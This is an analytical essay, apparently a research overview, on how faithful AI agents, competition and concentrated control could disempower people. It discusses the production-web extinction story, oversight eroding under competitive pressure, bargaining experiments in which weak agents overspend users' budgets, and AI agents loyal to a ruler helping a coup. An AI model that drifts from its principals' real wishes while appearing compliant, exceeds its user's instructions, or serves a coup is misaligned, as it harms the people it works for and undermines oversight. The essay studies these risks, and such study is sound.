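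Critch told several versions of the story, all ending in human extinction, to show how little the details matter. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Governments could shut down the web of companies only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The fastest version starts with free bargaining software, and early in the second year, factories that build more factories are spreading across the planet.

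Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to play out among many agents no matter which of them carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. It acts as a control loop that keeps eliminating slower ways of producing things, including those that involve humans.

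Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough, just as it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. He would also try to reduce the competitive pressure. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports one in which regulators' solutions compete, so that regulation keeps up with technology.

### Where would a faithful company go wrong?

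The story leaves out what the companies' owners wanted. Critch describes each company's objective loosely as maximising production, and its true objective as a large, opaque set of parameters left over from training. In the comments on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company would have such an objective if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. He accepted that an aligned company would automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but asked where it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that if food and oxygen were running short, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as it had on everything else, and that well before then an aligned chief executive would explain to the board what was going wrong.

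Critch answered with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. At first the board meets the executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop together, and antitrust law makes such agreements harder. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his story it declines gradually, always with a board's consent.

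Christiano replied that an executive that kept its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wanted was a central example of misalignment. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

The two men are partly arguing about a word. If a board tells its executive to stop asking, the executive stays within its mandate when it doesn't ask, so Critch's boards could lose most of their real authority to agents that remained faithful. But a faithful agent would not knowingly suffocate its shareholders to raise production, because no board would mean that by its instructions. Critch's ending therefore requires something else to go wrong. The agents might stop being faithful after years without correction. Or every board might know that the air is getting worse, but also know that if its company alone stopped polluting, it would go bankrupt and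 the air would get worse anyway. In that case, everyone could die because the boards failed to agree, even if the agents stayed faithful throughout.

### Copying a ruthless rival

Christiano doubted that competition would force people to give up what they cared about. He based this on an idea he had described two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

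Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. The same reasoning applies when the competitor is a ruthless human. If the factory owner's rival cares only about growth, she can have her agents run her factory exactly as his agents run his, and later spend the profits on handmade chairs.

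She may not even have to wait. In his exchange with Critch, Christiano considered someone who saves 95% in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Her share falls less than that on the simplest assumption, which is that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income people reinvest. Her wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup>, or about 6,900, so her share falls by just under a third.

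The assumption can fail, however, partly because people care about things other than influence. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining influence, while everyone else spends a tenth of theirs. The group will end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, but the AI safety writer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

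Some goals are also easier to pursue through agents. Checking that a factory grew is easier than checking that its workers led decent lives, so people may find it easier to build agents and institutions that pursue growth, and to agree on growth as a common aim. Someone whose goals depend on people staying alive also has to protect them during the competition, which a rival without such goals doesn't have to do.

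Wei Dai also argued that an agent that defers to its user will lose to one that plans ruthlessly, because people make mistakes about what will serve them in the long run and a deferential agent will go along with those mistakes. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad orders, such as to make money and then ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than orders like "Start a car company". Broad orders would probably keep the user competitive, but they give the agent a far larger mandate than the factory owner's buying agent has, and the user would have to trust it with nearly all the decisions.

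The board-game argument also assumes that one player's loss is the other's gain. A small game from the forum discussions of strategy-stealing shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose either factory owner can start a price war, which has a 60% chance of giving the whole market to whoever starts it and a 40% chance of bankrupting both. He values winning the market at 3 and everything else at 0. She also values winning at 3 and joint bankruptcy at 0, but she values his winning at 2, because the town would still have good chairs.

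She moves first and can start the war, wait, or sell out to him. If she waits, he gets the same choice, and if he also waits, each has an even chance of winning. He won't wait, because starting the war is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and waiting is worth only 1.5. So her options are worth:

- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if she starts the war
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she waits and he starts it
- 2 if she sells out.

She sells, although she has the same powers as he does and moves first. She could copy his strategy, but that would risk something she cares about and he doesn't. Her agents would correctly advise her to sell.

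### When institutions no longer need people

Copying a rival's strategy helps only people who still have money or votes to use. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might gradually lose both. In their view, people deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than it appears to, because nobody has seen how institutions behave without it.

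Consumers account for around 70% of US spending, and workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less money to spend and therefore less influence over what companies make.

Commenters on the paper discussed two imaginary companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a human for $5,000 and five AI workers for another $5,000, while the other employs ten AI workers. If a human and an AI worker produce the same amount, the second company makes ten units for every six from the first, and investors will prefer it. This could happen even if the second company's agents are entirely faithful to its owners. The main reply in the discussion was that it doesn't matter much who makes the decisions if humans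 still receive the proceeds, since the owners are people and will want to spend the profits. That doesn't protect people who own no shares and have only their labour to sell.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen in a booming economy if AI companies outbid people for land and energy.

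Culture has depended on people too. Useful recipes and crafts spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them, while ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems create and pass on ideas, some ideas could spread because they suit AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, fairly harmless example in "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it so widely that they became part of the training data for later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

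Faithful agents would not prevent such changes, because each could be giving its user the songs or company she asked for. People might still produce more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

The argument about the state is the most worrying, because faithful agents could make matters worse. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police and army, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI soldiers that were faithful to him might not refuse. Governments have also had to keep citizens productive and reasonably cooperative to collect taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. The comparison is loose,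 since an oil state still needs officials and soldiers. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that otherwise agrees strongly with their paper, questions whether the link between taxes and representation is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up to work.

These institutions may not keep one another in check. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. If the state tried to protect people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they read, and voters would find it harder to hold the state to account. Giving voters more power would leave the state more exposed to whatever shaped their opinions. Companies would use their profits to influence both laws and culture, as tobacco companies did for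 decades.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral within government. Human deliberation starts to look like a waste of time compared with a fast algorithm, so governments delegate more, and people lose the skills they would need to challenge the results. Power moves away from them even though they keep their votes and formal authority.

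These arguments explain how people could lose influence but don't show how likely that is. Kulveit and colleagues list basic open questions, such as how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even in the military, the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly.

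Critics in the forum discussions also thought that the power most of the mechanisms take from workers and voters would more likely end up with a few shareholders or rulers than with nobody. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* attributes a related assumption to the economist Tyler Cowen, that humans will own every AI and therefore control it. It replies that many owners will let their AIs run autonomously because this is more efficient. But an owner who does so still has a faithful agent, provided that it obeys her when she decides to intervene. If nobody can regain control of it, the argument is no longer about faithful agents.

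### Two teams, one week at a time

A commenter discussing Kulveit and colleagues' paper reduced the worry to two teams of humans and AI. Both start with their humans in charge, and each week they decide whether the humans should stay in charge the next week. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, as long as its humans are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The commenter predicted that this would be Team A, but that its humans would no longer be in charge.

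If the teams start out equal, Team B loses in the first week however little its caution costs, because a team that is 0.1% weaker is still weaker. The result comes almost entirely from the rule that only one team survives. Suppose instead that both survive, and that oversight makes Team B a fraction *c* weaker each week than it would otherwise have been. After *n* weeks, its power compared with Team A's is:

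(1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Weekly cost of oversight | Team B's power after a year, compared with Team A's | Time until Team B is half as powerful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | about 13 years |
| 1% | 59% | 69 weeks |
| 5% | 7% | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 0.4% | 7 weeks |

A loss that sounds small can therefore be ruinous if Team B takes it every week. But the weekly loss probably isn't fixed, because a delay sets Team B back more when everyone is growing faster. Suppose oversight cuts Team B's growth rate by a tenth. By the time Team A has doubled ten times, Team B has doubled nine times, so it is half as powerful as Team A. That takes about 234 years if Team A grows 3% a year, or ten months if it doubles every month. Either way, Team B is 512 times richer than when it started. It has lost relative influence, but it can easily look after its people unless Team A attacks it or outbids it for something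 both need.

A critic of the model suggested that Team B should ask its AI to make its *humans* as powerful as possible. The AI could then compete just as hard as Team A's, while leaving the humans to decide how to use the resources in the long run. The extra cost would be keeping the humans alive, and the critic estimated that feeding everyone would take about 1% of world GDP. Another commenter objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take nearly all of today's GDP. Both agreed that the share of GDP needed would shrink as the economy grew.

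The critic expected Team B to be set back mainly once, while making sure that its AI was aligned. That setback can be large, though it doesn't grow every week. Suppose the teams are in a race that only one can win, and Team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. Without any delay, it wins half the time. If it spends a month checking its AI, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work succeeds only half the time, Team B wins with a trustworthy AI one time in six.

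Whether the disadvantage is one-off or permanent depends on what "in charge" means. If Team B's humans want to keep making the decisions, they will be at a disadvantage every week. If they only want to own the proceeds and be able to change the goal later, a faithful AI can give them that with little disadvantage. But after several years of handing over decisions, they might not understand enough to change the goal sensibly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. By that standard, Team A's humans could hand over decisions this week without being permanently disempowered, if they could realistically take charge again later.

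There is some evidence that people do less oversight when it slows them down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This fits the model's assumption that oversight slows people down, but it doesn't show that careful companies lose to careless ones. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to face competition from people working with AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these human-AI teams won while their output drifted away from what people value, important work would start to drift long before anyone formally handed over control. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a possibility and did not test it.

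### Agreements made through agents

All these races look less dangerous if faithful agents warn the people they work for. The owner's planning agent could tell her that she and her rival are heading for a result neither wants. It could then work out a deal with his agent so that both owners keep reviewing and each gets 3 points instead of 2.

A commenter on Critch's story made the same argument about countries. Good AI advisers would warn the leaders of the US and China that an uncontrolled race could kill everyone, including them. These governments are few enough to bargain, and strong enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller countries. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. The commenter admitted that they might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world, but thought they probably wouldn't.

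Kulveit and colleagues also want better tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that represent people's interests and remain competitive. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic. It questions how people could coordinate to limit the use of AI, which involves far more people and companies than developing it, if they can't coordinate to pause its development.

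Agents can get their principals out of a race only if the principals listen. A faithful agent can tell an owner that her business will be unrecognisable in ten years, but she may care more about this quarter's orders, or ask it not to raise the subject again. The agent would be serving her wishes if it went along with her, but she might still end up miserable.

Enough competitors also have to join. If the two chair factories agree to keep reviewing and a third opens without reviews, the third will take customers from both. The deal must be legal too. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, and a promise to answer customers more slowly might look a lot like such an agreement.

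Each side also needs to be able to check that the other is keeping its promise, and software might make this easier. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. In the chair-makers' dilemma, the owner could submit a program that keeps the reviews if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise drops them. If her rival submits the same program, both keep reviewing and get 3 points. If he changes his so that he can drop the reviews, hers will detect the difference and drop them too, which leaves him with at most 2 points. Neither gains by changing the program, so they escape the dilemma without needing to trust each other.

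That program is fragile, because a single extra space in his code would end the deal. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, recalled a similar tournament in which many entrants' programs looked for a string of characters that they took to mean "I will cooperate with you". A cheat could put that string in a program that didn't cooperate. Real AI agents are also much harder to read than a few lines of code. Even if the rival let the owner inspect his agent, which would reveal a lot about his business, she would need to know that it was the agent he actually used.

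The promise must also be binding. A principal can normally give her agent new instructions whenever she likes, but if the rival can do that, his agent's promise lasts only until he changes his mind. For the deal to be worth much, he and the owner must each give up some control over their agents, perhaps by letting an outside body block certain changes. Giving up that control would give them both more control over what happens to their trade.

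Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In one of Critch's shorter stories, two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have, and a false alarm kills everyone. The outcome is much the same whether the systems retaliate automatically or people retaliate based on the systems' information. Another commenter on the post suggested that this could happen even with mostly faithful AI, if the AI advisers on both sides were bad at bargaining but so good at nearly everything else that leaders trusted them when they sincerely recommended an automatic threat. The commenter who was hopeful about the US and China thought leaders were unlikely to leave such a decision completely to advisers who were so bad at it, and expected AI that powerful to forecast the danger. But the leaders might not find out how bad the advisers were at bargaining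 until they had already made the threat.

Finally, the parties need to reach a deal while each still has something to offer. The two chair-makers can bargain because each can hurt the other by dropping the reviews. If his agents were much better than hers, he might win her customers without making any promises.

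## Individuals, companies and states with unequal agents

Agents can also be unequal inside the factory. The owner's hiring agent sets the shifts of the forty people on the floor, none of whom yet has an agent to negotiate for them. Suppose each worker gets one that can apply employment law, read the new rota as soon as it comes out, and negotiate all night with the hiring agent over a single day off.

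Giving everyone a personal AI representative is one of the more hopeful ideas for keeping ordinary people in control, but only if each person really controls their own. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that agents are likely to follow the pattern of today's online platforms, with users guiding them but developers keeping ultimate control. They call such agents "double agents". For example, a free agent that a recruitment company gives to a worker might favour the company's clients.

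### Kulveit's objection

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommended giving individuals AI representatives. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote it, argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that these would help but would not be enough, because companies and states pursue goals too. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world today and that companies and states have 20% each. These figures are not measurements, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

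He expects companies and states to get AI representatives as well. He thinks it would be strange if ordinary people had faithful agents and the US government had none. Companies have already started. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

If AI helped everyone equally, the shares would stay the same, but Kulveit worries that it will help companies and states more than individuals. If AI doubled what individuals could do and multiplied what companies and states could do by five, individuals' share would fall from 60% to 37.5%, even though they could do more than before.

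One reason to expect this is that companies and states can buy more computation. Kulveit thinks every citizen might get some minimum, while anyone willing to pay would get far more. The worker's agent might spend ten seconds on a contract that the other side's agent had redrafted a thousand times.

Another reason is that companies would no longer have to depend on human brains. A brain is good at running one person, but a company has to divide its thinking among many people, who misunderstand one another and wait for meetings. Someone in a dispute with a large company is therefore up against other humans, and can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit bets that moving Google onto computers would be easier than moving a person. The factory has already largely moved, since its agents pass orders to one another without a meeting.

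Finally, a company can design its agents to work together and share everything they know, while agents that serve forty workers have to reconcile forty people's wishes. One worker may want night shifts for the extra pay, and another may have to collect her children at three. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some support for this difference. It reports that current agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, but struggle when they have to treat each other as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The company's agents are mostly in the first situation and the workers' agents in the second. Better agents may overcome this difficulty, but they will still have to resolve conflicts between the workers' wishes.

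The argument is less convincing when it treats companies as rivals to people in general, since a company whose agents are faithful still passes its gains on to its shareholders. But this makes people unequal, because a factory owner gains from both her personal agent and her company's agents, while a worker who owns no shares gains only from his personal agent.

### Better agents and better lawyers

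A gap between agents may seem familiar, since anyone who sues a big company today will probably face better lawyers than their own. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice, but it leaves open whether people should judge differences between agents more strictly.

Facing an opponent with a better AI agent is probably a greater disadvantage than facing one with a better lawyer. Even the best lawyer needs sleep and overlooks things, while AI agents may have no comparable limits. She can also take only so many cases, so a company saves her for the big ones and assigns someone junior to a customer who disputes an €80 bill. But the company can use a copy of its best agent in every dispute, paying only for the computation. Liang and Xu make a similar point about purchasing, where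 automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers that it could never afford to negotiate with one by one.

The number of agents also matters. Sharp and colleagues say that using many agents in parallel is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. They add that agents that are too similar duplicate one another's work, so a company with a thousand copies of one agent doesn't get a thousand times the benefit.

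Skill also has limits in some negotiations. If the old mill asks €400 for a load of timber and another mill sells the same timber for €340, the factory's buying agent can go to the other mill. Even a brilliant agent can't get the old mill more than €340 from a buyer who knows about the other offer. A weak agent is at much greater risk when its user has no alternative or the contract is too complicated for it to follow.

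The comparison with lawyers partly favours agents, because many people who could use a lawyer don't have one. For them, a mediocre agent that fills in forms and claims the benefits they are entitled to could be a huge improvement, and it wouldn't matter if a millionaire's agent did the same job better. In a lawsuit or an auction, though, the user's result depends on how good the other side's agent is, so raising the minimum quality of agents helps much less.

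Kulveit says he isn't sure how much a gap in ability between agents would change the results, and that nobody has a good theory of it. His research group had to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AIs for lack of money, though others have run some.

### Agents that bargain for people

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated haggling between nine language models over electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price. The selling agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buying agent had a budget. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, using 50 products and five budgets.

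Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing of models they studied. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Compared with that baseline, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models took in 7% to 14% less.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. With the weakest model selling, the best and worst buyers' discounts were only 2.6 percentage points apart. With the weakest model buying, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. This is mildly reassuring for shoppers. It may be less reassuring for the forty workers, who are selling their labour, although haggling over a car is not much like negotiating a wage.

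Weak agents also went against their users' instructions. One small model exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, which could put a poor user into debt. Rich users got smaller discounts, because agents with generous budgets tended to settle as soon as the price was affordable.

The simulations had no human users, so they could not show whether the losers would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. In December 2025 the company's AI, Claude, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

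Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had filled in a survey. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

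People did better with Opus than with Haiku, completing about two more deals in the mixed runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and saw the results of both. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

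Anthropic takes this to mean that people on the losing side of such a market might not realise it. It could also mean that people cared more about getting a snowboard they liked than about two or three dollars, in which case they lost little that mattered to them. The experiment is too small to distinguish these explanations, and the participants were volunteers from a company that sells both models. They could also compare their results with what another agent would have got them, which most people couldn't do. A worker in the chair factory, for example, would see only the shifts his own agent negotiated.

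In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each gave away a book and let an agent trade for another one. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books the same way as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users, rather than because they traded badly. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times and found that an agent's model affected its negotiations more than its instructions did.

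However, more capable models don't always get better deals. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the most capable group never did. But a model's share of the gains depended more reliably on which company made it than on how capable it was. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, did worst as a seller against other companies' models.

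Instructions mattered more in this study too. How patient each agent was told to be had the biggest influence on how the two sides split the gains. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Perhaps telling an agent that it can wait helps more than telling it to be tough. If so, a poorer user could get some of the advantage for free, at least until the other side did the same.

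Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make the results equal, because someone who knows what to ask for can get more from it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated for themselves.

People with weak agents could still be better off than they would be in a world without agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of group negotiations, found that trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal created more combined value for the two sides than trades people had proposed unaided. A worker could get a smaller share of a more valuable deal and still end up with more. But small losses could add up if the same side had the weaker agent in every negotiation for years.

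### Joining forces

A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that the workers' agents don't have to bargain separately. The commenter argued that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantages of coordination.

In the factory, for example, the owner can replace any one worker within an hour, so a single worker's agent has almost nothing to bargain with, however capable it is. The workers have always had more power together in principle, because she can't replace all forty in a morning, but to use it they have to agree on what to ask for and trust one another not to give in. Their agents could compare everyone's preferences overnight, find a rota that all forty prefer to the current one, and tell the hiring agent that nobody will come in on Monday without it.

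This is a good answer to the coordination problem. It works less well against the other advantages that Kulveit describes, since the owner can still pay for more computation. It also depends on the factory needing the workers. If machines could do all forty jobs, a strike would put no pressure on the owner, however well the workers' agents organised it.

Wealth would matter even if companies had no agents. Another commenter imagined a world in which only individuals have AI advisers, all equally intelligent. The richest people could still gain influence faster than everyone else, because their advisers could use strategies that need a lot of money to start with.

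### A parliament of agents

Some people have proposed removing these advantages by putting everyone's agents under the same rules. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate that reads every proposed law and votes on it according to the citizen's preferences. Citizens rarely have time to do this themselves, so they elect representatives every few years. A commenter on Kulveit's post suggested a similar scheme, in which the government would run an equally powerful agent for each citizen and the agents would debate like a giant parliament.

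In such a parliament, a rich citizen has one vote and no better agent than anyone else. But much depends on how well the agents know what people want. Suppose that 55% of a million citizens favour a law, and that each agent reads its citizen correctly 61% of the time, as the agents did with books. About 51.1% of the agents will vote for the law, so it will still pass, because the mistakes on the two sides largely cancel out.

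Suppose the agents get better at recognising people who oppose the law, reading 75% of them correctly, but still read only 61% of its supporters correctly. The agents are more accurate overall, but only 44.8% of them will vote in favour, and the law will fail against the wishes of the majority. If all the agents run on the same model, a lopsided error like this is quite possible. Agents that knew their citizens well would make fewer mistakes than agents that had chatted with them about books for five minutes, but even a small bias towards one side could decide a close vote.

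*Habermolt* (2026), which studies a platform where AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, warns that agents could distort collective decisions while appearing to give everybody a say, and that the people affected might not notice. A government could check for this by asking a random sample of citizens how they would have voted themselves.

Accurate votes might not be enough either. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), when an AI system produces agreement without human deliberation, people lose the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and, in the end, binding. People who have argued about a law and lost at least know why the other side wanted it. If their agents argued for them, they may see no reason to accept the result. The paper suggests keeping AI help optional, offering people several choices instead of one recommendation, and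 having humans approve what the AI writes.

The parliament also doesn't control what happens outside it. Companies and rich citizens could still use better agents to influence what people want, or to get around the laws the parliament passes. The commenter who proposed the government-run version accepted this, and concluded that it would be safe only if the government banned all competing AI, which would take an extraordinarily powerful government.

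A more modest proposal is "universal basic agency", which Sharp and colleagues discuss. The idea is that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones or more of them. The state could run these agents itself or help people pay for private ones. If it relied on a single provider, citizens could be locked in, with no competitor to switch to.

A single public provider would be especially awkward for someone with a complaint against the state. A worker appealing his tax bill would have to rely on an agent supplied by the same state that taxed him. Countries with public defenders handle a similar conflict by making the lawyer's professional duty to the client, even though the state pays the fee. Public agents would need an equally firm duty to their users, and a choice of providers would make it easier to leave one that neglected it.

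*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another suggestion, to certify agents so that a person's agent deals only with others of similar ability. This would remove much of the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, but a company with an excellent agent has little reason to agree to it unless the law requires it.

### Who keeps the state committed

Kulveit's own remedy also relies on the state. He thinks people need institutions that protect and increase what individuals can do, including something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

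Unlike a personal agent, a state can set rules that protect people however badly their agents bargain. For example, if the law guarantees every worker eleven hours' rest between shifts, an employer's agent can't bargain them away from a worker with a weaker agent. A state can also tax whoever gains most from better agents and use the money to buy better agents for everyone else. But in Kulveit's illustration the state is one of the parties whose share might grow at the expense of individuals, so citizens would need some way to keep it acting in their interests.

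A bargaining model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the difficulty clearer. It is about humans who bargain with AI, but Mohseni notes that if the AI has no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. Suppose that party is the state. Call everything there is to divide 1, and suppose the state could produce a fraction θ of its full output without its citizens. If it gives them a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces 1 − *x*. A state that cares only about its own output will therefore agree only if

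*x* < 1 − θ

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive, so that citizens can live as well as before on a fifth of them. A state that would lose 30% of its output without its citizens can give them that fifth and still have more left than it would without them. If it would lose only 10%, it would have more without them.

Citizens could still have some leverage if they could make trouble. In the model, if the state doesn't need them at all, they have leverage only if they can deprive it of more than a fifth of what it could produce. As the state gets richer, any given strike or blockade would take away a smaller fraction of that. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make the police much better at predicting and preventing unrest.

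Otherwise the citizens have to hope that the state cares about them. They have some reason to hope, since states already look after many people who produce nothing for them, such as the very old, though most of those people can vote and have relatives who work. A government that got much richer could also keep its citizens comfortable for a tiny share of its income. But in Mohseni's model, if the stronger side always has a use for more resources, the amount it must care about the weaker side approaches complete devotion as it becomes more capable. Few politicians want endless resources for themselves, but a state in an arms race might, because its rival could spend on weapons what the state spent on its citizens.

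Mohseni also draws on the idea from conflict theory that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. So citizens should try to get their safeguards while the state still needs their work and taxes. For instance, they might insist that the mandates of the army's and the tax office's agents expire every year unless an elected assembly renews them. The state would then still need something from its citizens after it stopped needing their labour. But this safeguard works only if some person or body is able and willing to switch off the army's agents when a mandate runs out.

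## When a few people command the agents

Suppose the army's agents do have a mandate that expires, and a month before it runs out, the president loses an election but wants to stay in office. Whether he can may depend on whom the agents are loyal to. Agents loyal to the state, or to whoever lawfully holds the office, will stop taking his orders when his term ends, but if they are loyal to him personally, he can renew their mandate just by telling them to continue.

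If the president stays, a human controls the country, because every agent obeys him and he can switch any of them off. Someone who asked only whether humans or machines were in charge would miss that, in a country of 50 million people, 49,999,999 have lost their say. In terms of the vote on stools, the president's decisiveness is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

*Concentrated control* is a situation in which a few people command most of what AI agents can do. They could be the heads of four companies and a general, so it doesn't require a dictator. It can also arise without a fault in any agent, because more faithful agents give those few people more complete control.

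### Why rulers have needed so many people

A ruler needs other people's help to arrest a judge. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, officials to throw out the result, engineers to cut off the opposition's broadcasts, and clerks to keep paying them all. Any of these people can refuse, resign, work slowly, ask for the order in writing or call a journalist.

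Suppose his plan depends on 100 people whom he can't replace in time, and each is 98% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. With 200 people, it is under 2%.

Real plotters improve their chances by choosing their accomplices, and one clerk's refusal rarely stops a plan. But refusals also spread, because a soldier who expects the others to back out has good reason to do the same.

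Now suppose faithful agents do 90 of the 100 jobs. Only ten people can still refuse, and the chance that all ten go along is about 82%. The agents won't tip off a journalist. They may also improve the plan, because a faithful agent passes on facts that matter to its principal. For example, it would tell the president that one regiment was wavering, and he could deal with it beforehand.

### Three routes to a coup

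*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power in this way. Davidson also discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper focuses mainly on three ways such a coup could happen.

A political or military leader could replace staff with agents that are loyal to the leader personally. Much of this could be legal and even popular, since agents may be cheaper and quicker than officials. Governments have already shown interest in replacing staff. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper report in which a US official described "replacing the human workforce with machines" as the goal of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Replacing officials isn't itself a coup, but it removes people who could have refused to take part in one, and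 the public may not notice whose orders the replacements put first.

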